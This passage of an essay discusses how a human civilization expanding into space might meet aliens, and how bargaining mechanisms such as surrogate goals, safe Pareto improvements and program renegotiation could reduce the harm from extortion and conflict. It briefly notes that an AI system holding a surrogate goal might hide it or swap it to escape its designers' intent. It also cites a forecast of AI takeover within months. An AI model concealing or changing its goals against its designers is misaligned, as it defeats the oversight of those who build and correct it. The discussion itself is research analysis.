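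MacAskill objected to this assumption in a written debate organised by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. Suppose Earth's civilization is on course to produce a value of V, but people could raise this to V+ or lower it to V−. It seems arbitrary to expect aliens to produce V rather than V+ or V−. MacAskill would rather ask how humanity's prospects compare with those of a civilization picked at random, and thinks people could reasonably conclude that humanity's are quite a bit better or worse.

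Riché replied that the choice hardly matters if V+ and V− differ from V by less than about 1%, and that assuming larger differences requires much more confidence about the effects of our actions. By this reasoning, the less people can change the value of the future, the safer it is to assume that civilizations are similar. But the work that Riché recommends can then achieve less, too.

Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, raised a related objection in Tremlett's debate. He said he has some control over what humans do in the future but none over what aliens do. Riché answered that the hypothesis is about how much value to expect from each civilization, not how much anyone can change it. This answers John's objection to the hypothesis, but his point still matters to anyone deciding what to do.

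Even if all civilizations have the same expected value, they may care about different things. If half are kind and half are cruel, and we can't tell which humanity will become, we should expect the same from humans as from aliens. But a kind civilization could still meet a cruel one, so Riché's hypothesis is no reason to expect peaceful meetings.

### What a second civilization adds

The comparisons so far add up each civilization's separate effects but leave out interactions between civilizations. If humans expand into a region near aliens, they create a border that would not otherwise exist, with new possible victims and threateners on both sides.

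DiGiovanni's condition can include this. The extension is a simplification that does not come from any of the works discussed here. As before, the harm from human expansion in itself is 1. Let k be the extra harm from conflict if there are aliens to meet, and let g be the suffering that human expansion prevents elsewhere. Expansion then causes a net harm of 1 + pk − g, and staying at home leads to an expected harm of psx, so expansion is the lesser evil only if

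$$x > \frac{1-g}{ps} + \frac{k}{s}$$

In the table, latecomers reach 85% of the space and g is zero.

| Chance that others colonize | x needed without conflict | x needed if conflict does as much harm as expansion itself (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.8 | 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Conflict makes little difference if aliens are unlikely, but nearly doubles the requirement if they are almost certain to be there. This weakens the argument that humans should expand because others will take the space anyway, since the aliens who would take it are also the ones humans could end up fighting.

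The size of k depends on who would otherwise hold the space. In a crowded universe, humanity's neighbours would meet each other in the region humans left empty, so staying at home would only move the borders. Human expansion might even reduce conflict there if humans were more peaceful than the civilizations that would have taken their place. But if only one other civilization is within reach, human expansion would create a border where there would otherwise be none.

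Compassion also affects k, because threats to create suffering work only against those who care about suffering. As human expansion becomes more humane, it causes less suffering directly, and extortion accounts for a larger share of the remaining danger.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise that blackmail between altruistic and indifferent civilizations could lead to the creation of minds designed to suffer. They expect this to use few resources, because uncooperative behaviour leaves everyone worse off. But they suggest that minds designed for intense experience could produce orders of magnitude more of it per unit of resources than minds designed for work. If the factor is a thousand, a civilization that used 0.1% of its resources to carry out threats could cause as much suffering as one that filled all its territory with suffering workers.

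### Could trade make up for the danger?

Meeting another civilization could also reduce suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think people could prevent most of the suffering of sentient machines without making the machines much less productive. If an indifferent neighbour could switch to painless methods by giving up 1% of its output, a compassionate civilization could offer it slightly more than that to switch. The agreement might cover millions of galaxies that humans could never conquer, and nobody would make the offer if humans had not expanded.

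Such deals face the problems of delivery, verification and trust that affect all trade between galaxies. They also give a neighbour a reason to cause suffering so that it can demand something in return for stopping. Trade can reduce total suffering only where a neighbour's ordinary activities already cause it, while threats can create suffering where there was none. Whether trade prevents more suffering than threats cause therefore depends on how many expanders use minds that suffer. If most do, a compassionate neighbour can prevent a great deal of suffering through trade. If their machines feel nothing, trade has little suffering to prevent, but the danger from threats remains.

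### Cosmic rescues

Humans might also relieve suffering that no expanding civilization had caused, such as that of wild animals on other planets. DiGiovanni calls such efforts cosmic rescues. If human expansion relieved more suffering than it created, even people who care only about suffering would have a reason to favour it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this is likely, based on an estimate whose inputs they call wild guesses:

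- There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains many things that people would care about after reflection.
- If it does, humanity's descendants spend 25% of their altruistic resources on reducing what is bad about them.
- For every unit of resources they spend on aims opposed to ours, they spend 40 on aims that we would share.
- Reducing existing harm is as efficient as creating new harm.

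The opposed aims then take up 1/40, or 2.5%, of these resources and create new harm. The rescues use 20% × 25% of the remaining 97.5%, which is about 5%. Expansion would therefore relieve twice as much harm as it creates. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, because the universe may not contain enough suffering for rescues to use that many resources.

DiGiovanni accepts the other inputs but not the ratio of 40 to 1. The people most likely to spread are those who want there to be more life, and they might try to help aliens by increasing their numbers. Efforts they consider altruistic could then increase extreme suffering. DiGiovanni considers 10 to 1 the highest reasonable ratio, which reverses the result.

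| Ratio of shared to opposed aims | Harm relieved | Harm created |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 21 to 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 4.5% | 10% |

The break-even point is about 21 to 1, and nobody can estimate the ratio well enough to say whether it is higher or lower than that. The result is just as sensitive to the chance that there is anything to rescue. If that chance is 5% instead of 20%, the break-even point rises to 81 to 1. Baumann observes that there is no evidence of widespread animal life in the universe, which is a reason to prefer a low estimate of that chance.

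The estimate also counts only the harm that people cause in pursuit of opposed aims. It leaves out conflict with other civilizations and incidental suffering in the sentient machines, simulations or wildlife that people spread for other reasons. Since DiGiovanni regards incidental suffering as a serious danger of expansion, adding these harms could reverse the result even at 40 to 1.

Rescues would be easiest where no technological civilization lives. DiGiovanni grants that they might take an advanced civilization relatively little effort, and that using a planet's resources could reduce wild animal suffering as a side effect, as cities may have done on Earth. But another expanding civilization's defences would keep rescuers out of its territory. Buhler also expects it to be far easier to create suffering than to reduce the suffering that other civilizations cause. Human expansion would therefore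 be least useful against suffering that a rival civilization causes on purpose. It would be most useful in places that nobody controls, but those are also the places where suffering is least certain to exist.

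## Methods that would make threats and bargaining less dangerous

Neither giving in nor refusing reliably protects a civilization from extortion, and two sides that know each other's strength can still go to war over incompatible commitments. Some researchers therefore accept that negotiations will sometimes fail and look for ways to make the failures less harmful. Their work is mostly about future AI systems on Earth, so applying it to aliens takes some extrapolation.

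### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adopts in addition to its existing goals, so that others will threaten something harmless instead of what the agent really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann first wrote about it publicly a year later.

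In Baumann's example, Alice worries about death threats, so she makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses his demand and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice is still alive. People can't easily change their values like this, but designers could build such a goal into an AI system.

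In the earlier extortion example, 80% of targets pay 10 units and the other 20% suffer harm worth 100 units. The table shows what changes if every threat aims at a surrogate goal. It measures losses by what the target originally cared about.

| Average per threat | Threat against the real goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Target's loss from payments | 8 | 8 |
| Target's loss from harm | 20 | 0 |
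| Threatener's gain | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The target has to want to avoid the spheres as much as the original harm, and give in to threats just as often. Extortion is therefore as rewarding as before, and a successful extortionist still grows more powerful.

Baumann sets several conditions for this to work:

- The threatener has to believe that the target cares about the surrogate goal. If it suspects a trick, it will threaten the real goal.
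- The surrogate has to be as good a target as the real goal, which means that the harmless threat should cost the threatener about as much to carry out and succeed about as often.
- The surrogate must not make extortion more attractive, since that would invite more threats or larger demands. Making it less attractive is risky too, because threateners might punish the target for adopting the goal, and they would aim the punishment at what it originally cared about.
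- The goal should not affect behaviour when nobody is making threats. Platinum spheres of exactly that size hardly ever occur, so Alice can otherwise live as before.
- A threatener that wants to raise the stakes should have no reason to add the real goal to its threat. It helps if larger spheres are worse, because the threatener can then threaten to make a larger one.

An AI system with a surrogate goal may also want to get rid of it. Once the system wants to avoid the creation of platinum spheres, it has a reason to hide this, or to adopt another surrogate goal so that threats target that instead. Its designers would have to prevent such changes.

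The second condition is difficult to meet because the target may not know what each threat would cost the threatener to carry out. Suppose the spheres turn out to cost 1.5 units, while the real harm costs 1. If targets give in to both threats 80% of the time, threatening to make spheres earns 7.7 units on average, while threatening the real harm earns 7.8, so the threatener goes back to threatening the real harm. Targets can prevent this by giving in to sphere threats about 81% of the time. Even if the spheres cost 5 units, giving in slightly more than 85% of the time would be enough, provided that targets still believe the threatener would make them. The target's average loss would then be 8.5 units, still far below 28. But a threatener that can make spheres for 1 unit would now gain 8.4 units per threat, so this protection makes extortion somewhat more attractive.

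A surrogate goal is of little use against a civilization that wants its victims to suffer. An extortionist that wants territory may be content to make platinum spheres, but a civilization that wants to punish a refusal would probably not see making them as punishment.

### Tests with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe are the first experiments with surrogate goals. They tried to make language models care about preventing others from burning money. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves the local market. In the surrogate version, the rival threatens to burn the $100.

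One experiment used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive surrogate threat and a pointless one. A model passed if it gave in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one, without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

Simply explaining the goal to the models worked badly, but a three-step method worked much better. The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh session with no mention of surrogate goals. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) matched the original responses slightly more closely but had more side effects. In 1,216 other situations that involved burning money, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

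The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all long outdated by 2026. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 scenarios. The models could only give in or refuse, and no threatener in the experiments could choose what to threaten. The experiments therefore show that an AI system can treat the two kinds of threat alike, but not that an extortionist would switch to the harmless kind.

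### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, no matter how the original bargaining would have gone. Most proposed settlements don't meet this standard. In an example from *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), someone can let Alice and Bob play a game of Chicken or give them $5 each. Which option is better depends on how they would have played. If each expects the other to swerve, both may prefer to play.

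*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each can use its army to claim the desert or only to defend its own land. If both claim the desert, they fight a devastating war. A country could also do without an army, but an armed rival would then invade it, so both arm themselves. Their parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions and can't predict what the commissions will do.

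The parliaments can still improve the result by agreeing on new instructions, under which neither country raises an army and each commission decides only whether to send its country's leader to claim the desert. The commissions must treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The table shows the real payoffs to countries A and B.

| What the commissions decide | With armies | With leaders only |
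|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3, −3 (war) | 1, 1 |
| Only A claims it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only B claims it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same claims. Neither country does worse in any row, and each gains four units if the commissions would have started a war. If the commissions play the game's symmetric equilibrium, each claims the desert a quarter of the time, and war would have broken out one time in 16 under the old instructions. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds to see that the new instructions are better.

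In general, let G be the original game, G′ the changed one, Π(G) the outcome that the representatives reach in G, and uᵢ the payoff to party i. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement if

$$u_i(\Pi(G')) \ge u_i(\Pi(G)) \quad \text{for every party } i$$

with certainty, not just on average. To prove that a change meets this condition, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions. Representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

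The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda gives single combat as an imperfect historical precedent. The simulated wars mentioned earlier would be a modern version of it, and each side could still bargain as hard as before.

The requirement that the game keep its structure can rule out obvious improvements. Suppose two players of Chicken gain a total of 6 units if they avoid a crash and lose a total of 18 if they don't. They could agree to replace real moves with symbolic ones, which would save 24 units whenever both refused to swerve. But if they kept the savings, they would have less to fear from a symbolic crash and might play more recklessly.

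In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) propose that before the game starts, the players sell an outsider the right to any savings from replacing a real crash with a symbolic one. If the outsider thinks a crash has a one-in-36 chance, the right is worth two thirds of a unit. The players can share that money whatever happens, and a symbolic crash still leaves them as badly off as a real one because the outsider receives the savings. Among expanding civilizations, a third neighbour could be the outsider, if the other two had a way to pay it.

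Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Safe improvements were much more common and larger when players could pay each other. But because payments could shift the gains from one player to the other, they also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use.

### Programs that read each other

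Someone still has to persuade both sides to use the same improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem for computer programs that can read each other's code before they act.

In one example, two AI assistants, A and B, are arranging a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 units to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, they don't meet and both get nothing. Each may insist on its favourite because it expects the other to give way.

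A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If that outcome is wasteful and the other side also has a renegotiation program, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both sides. If the proposals match, the two sides adopt that outcome. Otherwise, they carry out their original plans. In the example, both programs could propose the third slot.

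Proposals can also conflict, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. A program can safely include outcomes that give the other side no more than that side would get by giving way completely, since these don't reward stubbornness. Under certain assumptions, each side then gets at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the meeting, this minimum is 1 unit for each side.

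We can apply the same rule to the extortion example, though DiGiovanni and colleagues don't. The target loses 10 units if it pays, and the threatener gains nothing if it backs down. These are each side's worst efficient outcomes, so the rule would replace the threatened harm with an outcome no worse than these for either side. For example, the target could destroy 10 units of its own resources and give the threatener nothing. If 80% of targets still paid, their average loss would fall from 28 units to 10. But the threatener would no longer lose anything when a threat failed, so threats could be profitable even if hardly any targets paid.

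The guarantee doesn't prevent every war. If two civilizations can divide a region in any proportion, the worst efficient split for either one leaves it with nothing. A war that leaves them with 50 and 30 units already gives both more than that, so the guarantee doesn't help. It helps only when a conflict would be worse for at least one of them than complete surrender, as a conflict involving deliberately inflicted suffering could be.

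The result also requires each side to know exactly what the other's program does and how it would have responded to a different program. It further requires that neither side expect the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda reports that the published version of the method offers the fallback so freely that an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. The agenda suggests making the offer conditional but says the mathematics still needs checking.

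A fallback can also make both sides more demanding. In the commitment race described earlier, A can bind itself to demand 65 units and B can bind itself to demand 45. If both commit, they fight. Suppose they agree to settle such a clash with a lottery that gives A 60 units on average and B 40. Each side now gains five units by committing, whatever the other does, so both will commit. This is harmless as long as both accept the lottery. But if A makes its demand expecting a lottery and meets a civilization that never agreed to one, the demand could cause a war.

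One possible safeguard is for each side to make the same demands it would make if it knew the other would refuse the fallback. Researchers have not settled whether the rule needs to be that strict, or whether it is enough that a side's demands don't depend on whether the other actually takes part.

### Revealing secrets conditionally

A civilization can sometimes avoid war by proving its strength, but the proof may also reveal information that helps an enemy attack. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts a model in which a country has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors sent to measure its army would also find the weak point. The other country won't attack without knowing where the weak point is, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one.

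We can add this problem to the earlier example in which a strong A expects 70 units from war and B expects 10. If A admits inspectors, B will offer 70 units. But suppose B could then use what it learned to do 20 units of damage. A would end up with 50, so it would rather keep the inspectors out and fight.

With conditional disclosure, A's program reveals A's secrets only if B's program will keep to an agreed plan and reveal what A needs to know. The plan could give A 75 units and B 25 and forbid B to attack the weak point. Both would then do better than in a war. If B's program doesn't meet the condition, A punishes B.

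The method removes one cause of war, the danger of revealing one's strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any feasible agreement can be stable if it gives each side at least what it could expect if the others punished it. But many agreements meet this condition, and the proof doesn't determine which one the two sides will choose, so they could still commit to incompatible demands.

If each program waits for the other to cooperate first, neither will ever finish. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having the programs occasionally cooperate without checking each other first. A shared random signal makes them do so at the same time, which leaves little opportunity to cheat.

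The copies that inspect each other, as Clifton suggested, could work inside a sealed computer to protect secrets. If a copy tried to send out anything that a program had refused to disclose, the computer would delete its contents.

### If only one side takes part

Only the target has to adopt a surrogate goal, although the threatener has to notice it and find it worth threatening. Oesterheld and Conitzer give another example of an improvement that only one side has to make. Two robots share a resource that the first has an incentive to steal, so the second guards it closely, which slows their work. The first robot's owner can prevent it from stealing and adjust its goals so that its other choices stay the same. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource so closely, and both owners do better whichever projects the robots choose.

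A side that can make binding commitments might prefer to use that ability to demand more. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that many opponents resist any commitment that leaves them worse off, but have no reason to resist a safe improvement, which does not.

Renegotiation and conditional disclosure require both sides to take part. If a civilization uses these methods but the other side doesn't have a suitable program, it acts as it otherwise would. It loses little, unless it has already made higher demands because it expected a fallback.

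Surrogate goals may also fail to deflect threats if several civilizations care about suffering, because a threat to cause suffering could gain more than a threat against one civilization's surrogate goal. Baumann points out that if Alice's relatives also want her to live, Bob can put pressure on the whole family by threatening her life, but a threat to make her platinum sphere affects only Alice. Similarly, if three compassionate civilizations would each give up 10 units of resources to prevent the same suffering, a threat to cause it could gain 30 units, while a threat against one civilization's surrogate goal could gain only 10. The three would need the same surrogate goal, which they might have to choose before they could talk to each other. Baumann suggests they might all pick the same obvious option, but doesn't know what it would be.

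### Checking commitments across light years

The methods that rely on reading each other's programs are the hardest to use between galaxies, because any copy would be long out of date when it arrived. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that AI systems trained separately, even on Earth, could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code or commitment strategies may be impractical and may lead to incompatible systems. Civilizations that arose independently would have had no chance to agree on a standard beforehand.

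*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that the advantage of committing first disappears if the other side observes the commitment with even slight noise. Such noise could weaken a surrogate goal or a promise of peace, but it could equally weaken a commitment to carry out a threat.

It may be easier to check what a civilization did than what its programs would do. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. For example, if two civilizations hold a lottery for a border galaxy, the winner can see whether the loser leaves, though it may have to wait millions of years. Neither side should therefore agree to anything that would leave it helpless if the other cheated, and a lottery is safer if both keep their defences. The desert agreement would be a poor model, because a country that gave up its army could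 lose even more to a cheat than in a war.

A fallback clause has an advantage over most treaties at these distances because two civilizations could write compatible clauses before they knew of each other, and it wouldn't matter whose came first. The clauses would take effect when the civilizations met. But each side would still have to recognise the other's clause and expect it to be honoured.

An enforcer at each settlement could shorten the delays. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every ship leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent AI to monitor the colony the ship founds, enforce contracts and prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Such an AI could keep human colonies from practicing extortion, but aliens would have no reason to let it monitor them. A jointly built enforcer, like the treaty-keeping successor that Clifton suggested, would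 be most practical where the two civilizations' settlements are only a few light years apart.

Forethought acknowledges that a shared flaw could put every colony at risk, and would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

### Would a stranger believe in a surrogate goal?

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that two of the conditions conflict. People learn what others value largely by watching what they do, but a good surrogate goal should hardly affect behaviour. If a civilization known for protecting animals says it also dreads platinum spheres, a stranger has little reason to believe it if the civilization has never done anything about them.

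The civilization could make its surrogate goal more believable by using some of its resources to prevent spheres. In the extortion example, the surrogate goal saves 20 units per threat, so this is worthwhile only if it uses fewer than 20 units per expected threat. The civilization could also build its AI systems so that outsiders can inspect their goals, though aliens may not understand what they see.

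However, aliens might already have discovered the idea themselves if it follows from general game theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, unless earlier decisions prevent it. Baumann imagines threateners explaining surrogate goals to their targets in return for slightly better terms.

A less arbitrary surrogate than a platinum sphere might also help. One possibility, which extends Baumann's conditions but is not Baumann's proposal, is a huge, pointless calculation. A threatener that could run suffering minds could run the calculation on the same computers, using about the same resources. If the answers were hard to find but easy to check, it could also prove from another galaxy that it had done the work, whereas recordings of suffering could be faked. This would give it a reason to prefer the harmless threat. But it would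 also make extortion practical at distances where a target might otherwise ignore a threat it couldn't check, so extortionists might collect more even if fewer minds suffered.

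## What research could settle before the first interstellar launch

Research on the first meeting with aliens could be useful today even if that meeting is hundreds of millions of years away. Cook, whose estimates put the chance of contact within the next thousand years close to zero, questions whether such research is premature, since humanity's descendants should have mature technology by then and no need of our guesses. But Cook also thinks people will probably hand control of the future, on purpose or by accident, to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any mental work a human can. Some of its features may then stay fixed, such as its values, the theory by which it makes decisions, and its commitments, and these would affect how it treats any aliens it meets.

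### How long an early choice would have to last

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill describes how a society could keep its institutions from changing. Its leaders write a constitution, build an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, give that AGI the power to do so, and store copies of the AGI in several places. The systems that do the daily work will learn and change, so the leaders periodically reload the original to check that its successors still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and letting them decide what the US Constitution means.

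Other sources of change could disappear around the same time. Digital minds don't have to die, designers can choose each new generation's values, and a civilization with nothing important left to invent need not fear that new technology will upset its institutions. MacAskill isn't very confident that any of this will happen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. One reader objected that several such systems with conflicting values might fight or compete, so that something like natural selection would keep changing which values survive.

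A lock-in might also end from within. *Until the stars burn out* compares it to factory farming, which people may give up because technology makes it unnecessary or because they decide it is wrong. It considers a lock-in that lasts 100 billion years on average. For contact with aliens, what matters is whether the lock-in survives until the meeting. If it has the same small chance of ending every year and lasts L years on average, the chance that it survives for t years is

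$$P = e^{-t/L}$$

| Average duration of the lock-in | Meeting after 200 million years | Meeting after 2 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million years | 1 in 500 million | practically zero |
| 100 million years | 14% | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 billion years | 82% | 14% |
| 100 billion years | 99.8% | 98% |

Even a constitution that lasted 10 million years would almost certainly be gone before the first meeting with aliens. The case for early research therefore depends on either a lock-in that lasts hundreds of millions of years or early choices that keep shaping whatever replaces the original system. Error-correcting copies make such durations conceivable, but nobody has experience with anything remotely similar.

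### Why a ship is hard to call back

A launch can lock in choices that the civilization at home later wants to change. Suppose people discover a mistake in a ship's instructions Δ years after launch and send a correction at the speed of light. If the ship travels at a fraction f of light speed, the correction reaches it Δ/(1 − f) years after launch, ignoring the expansion of space.

If people discover a mistake 50 years after launch and immediately send a correction at the speed of light, it will reach a ship travelling at half that speed 100 years after launch. It will take 5,000 years from launch to reach a ship at 99% of the speed of light, and half a million years at 99.99%. A fast ship may have landed and built many others by then. Over the largest distances, the expansion of space can keep the correction from ever arriving.

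The ship also has to accept the correction. If it obeys orders sent after launch, it might obey forged ones from a rival on Earth or from aliens who have studied its communications. Its builders could prevent this by making it ignore all such orders, but then it would keep every mistake they made. Someone has to choose between these risks before the ship leaves.

### How soon the choices may come

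In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the company Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an AI-driven acceleration as large as the one they now infer was below 4%. A surprise this large is a reason to prepare for such AI to arrive early and to distrust precise forecasts of when it will.

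According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that there are many sceptics.

These are forecasts about AI, and a launch could come much later. *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that AI may compress a century of economic growth into a decade or less, which would make it plausible that people develop space within two decades. Either way, the AI comes before the launch. If its developers set its bargaining habits before anyone designs a starship, research on those habits has to be done by the time the AI is complete.

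### Which questions can wait

*Carving up the future* recommends working out which questions people can't put off and settling procedures rather than outcomes. It compares us to the people of 1494, when Spain and Portugal agreed to divide between themselves lands they had barely begun to explore.

One way to sort the questions is by what happens if nobody answers them. Some need early answers because an AI system or a ship will act on some answer from the start, whether or not anyone chose it. Others can be left to later agents, who will know more and still be free to act. A few depend on evidence that exists only in another civilization's territory.

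| Question | When it needs an answer |
|---|---|
| How should the system respond to threats? | Before launch |
| Whose orders may change a ship's instructions? | Before launch |
| Could the software that runs the expansion suffer? | Before launch |
| Where should a border run, and who gets a disputed galaxy? | Later |
| What should people do with the galaxies they settle? | Mostly later |
| What do our actual neighbours value? | Only after contact |
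| Does a particular neighbour keep its promises? | Only after contact |

Founders should make **commitments about threats** before launch, because a system without a policy will still tend to respond to threats in certain ways, and an extortionist can exploit those tendencies. If the founders choose a policy before they know of any neighbour, that neighbour can't have pressured them into it. But the policy may clash with the neighbour's own commitments, so the founders should commit to as little as possible. For example, they could rule out making threats without deciding how much territory to demand.

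Rules for borders can mostly wait, since a sensible border depends on where the two civilizations meet and what each can defend. The founders only need to ensure that the first settlers to meet aliens can negotiate and don't attack by default.

Research on Earth cannot determine the values of particular neighbouring civilizations. At best, it could estimate how common different kinds of values are among expanding civilizations.

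### Should anyone study alien values now?

In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, Buhler proposed research on alien values. He wants to know whether meetings with aliens would lead to cooperation or conflict, whether space is better off under human or alien control, and whether humanity should specialise in something that aliens will neglect. As far as he knew, nobody was working on the subject. He argues that predicting alien values is no harder than modelling how aliens spread, and that researchers already study how aliens might evolve, as the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum does in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*.

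The comparison makes the proposal look more promising than it is. Researchers can test models of how aliens spread against the lack of visible alien civilizations and the timing of events in Earth's history, but no observation limits what aliens might value nearly as tightly.

As the commenter objected, a superintelligence would do most of this research better. The lock-in argument justifies doing research now only if it could change an early design. For example, evidence that most expanding civilizations are probably indifferent to suffering would give developers a stronger reason to expect threats against compassionate goals and to prepare a surrogate goal. A finding about alien art or family life would not affect any decision that has to be made this century.

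Another commenter argued that a civilization that sees no others can't know whether it is the first, and that all civilizations in that position may reason the same way. The commenter concluded that each should act as if it were first, so that the one that really is takes proper care with its AI. Buhler called this a good point but doubted that everyone should act this way, given the harm that conflict between civilizations could do. A civilization that is sure it came first has little reason to prepare for neighbours.

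### The cosmic host

The commenter looks for the rule that would be best for all civilizations in the same position, including those that never meet. Bostrom takes this idea much further in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), a draft in outline form. His "cosmic host" is the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. Its members might be civilizations that fill galaxies, superintelligences, beings who run our world as a simulation, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite or part of a multiverse and because we may live in a simulation. He doesn't rely on aliens within the observable universe, whose existence he considers far from certain.

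The host may have norms, and it may be prudent for newcomers to respect them because the host could reward or punish newcomers. There may also be a moral reason, just as you may owe it to the other passengers in a train's sleeping compartment to leave the window open if they all want it open, even if you are strong enough to shut it. Bostrom also asks why humans, with their odd evolutionary history, should be better judges of morality than the average member of the host.

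Bostrom concludes that people should design any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates widely, respects others' preferences and uses only a permitted share of its resources for its own purposes. It wouldn't set cosmic norms alone. Votes on them might be allocated by civilization, energy or seniority, and Bostrom warns against insisting on the scheme that seems fairest to us. If the powerful agents that shape these norms were fighting each other, a good citizen might propose settlements or promote laws of war, though clumsy meddling could draw it into the fight.

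Bostrom thinks the host might accept humanity leaving all this to its wiser descendants, provided that they will want to follow its norms. But some reasons to accept a norm depend on ignorance. Suppose a rule against extortion leaves the weaker of two civilizations 30 units better off and the stronger one 10 units worse off. Before they meet, a civilization with an even chance of being either expects to gain 10 units on average. Once they have met and compared their strength, the stronger one knows it would lose by the rule. If Bostrom is right, waiting for better information can remove the motive for an agreement, so some norms are easiest to adopt before contact.

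### Cooperation without communication

Members of the host may never be able to exchange messages. Bostrom suggests they could still coordinate if each models the others and bases its choices on what it expects them to choose. Caspar Oesterheld set out a related idea in 2017, which others call evidential cooperation in large worlds. It relies on civilizations reasoning alike, which makes one's choice evidence of what another will choose.

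Suppose civilization A can give up 1 unit to do something that B values at 10, and B can do the same for A. They will never meet, so A has to help within its own territory. If B hates suffering, for example, A could switch to painless methods in its factories. Let p be the probability that B helps if A does, and q the probability that B helps if A doesn't. A should help if

$$10p - 1 > 10q, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p - q > 0.1$$

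The case for helping is strong for near-copies, where p − q is close to 1, but p − q may be close to zero for civilizations with different histories and ways of reasoning. Someone who accepts causal decision theory won't help even a perfect copy, because A's choice has no effect on B.

If this works, it could reduce suffering in places that no one from Earth will ever reach. But the same modelling could also make threats possible. A civilization might resolve to create suffering unless others it will never meet do what it wants, and rely on them to work this out without receiving a message. It would have no way to see whether anyone obeyed.

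Such a threat is much weaker than one between neighbours. The threatener gains nothing if the target ignores demands it has only inferred, and a threatener that models the target correctly will know this. The target can also imagine countless threateners with opposite demands, and has no good way to tell which exist. The danger is greatest for a system that models distant minds in detail and regards their imagined demands as binding. Refusal still isn't completely safe, because a threatener could misjudge its target and cause the suffering anyway. Bostrom writes in his draft that "Game theory may be morally suspect", and that the host may judge newcomers by how they reached their decisions as well as by what they decided.

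### A chain of assumptions

In March 2026, the researcher who runs a project called *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* published a critique of Bostrom's argument. According to the critique, the argument depends on a chain of assumptions:

1. Rationality, in some form, is a useful way to understand superintelligences and aliens.
2. At least some advanced civilizations can coordinate on a large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
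4. Some of those preferences bind us morally, or give us prudent reasons to comply.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

If each of the five assumptions has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is 33%. If each has a 50% chance, the probability is 3%.

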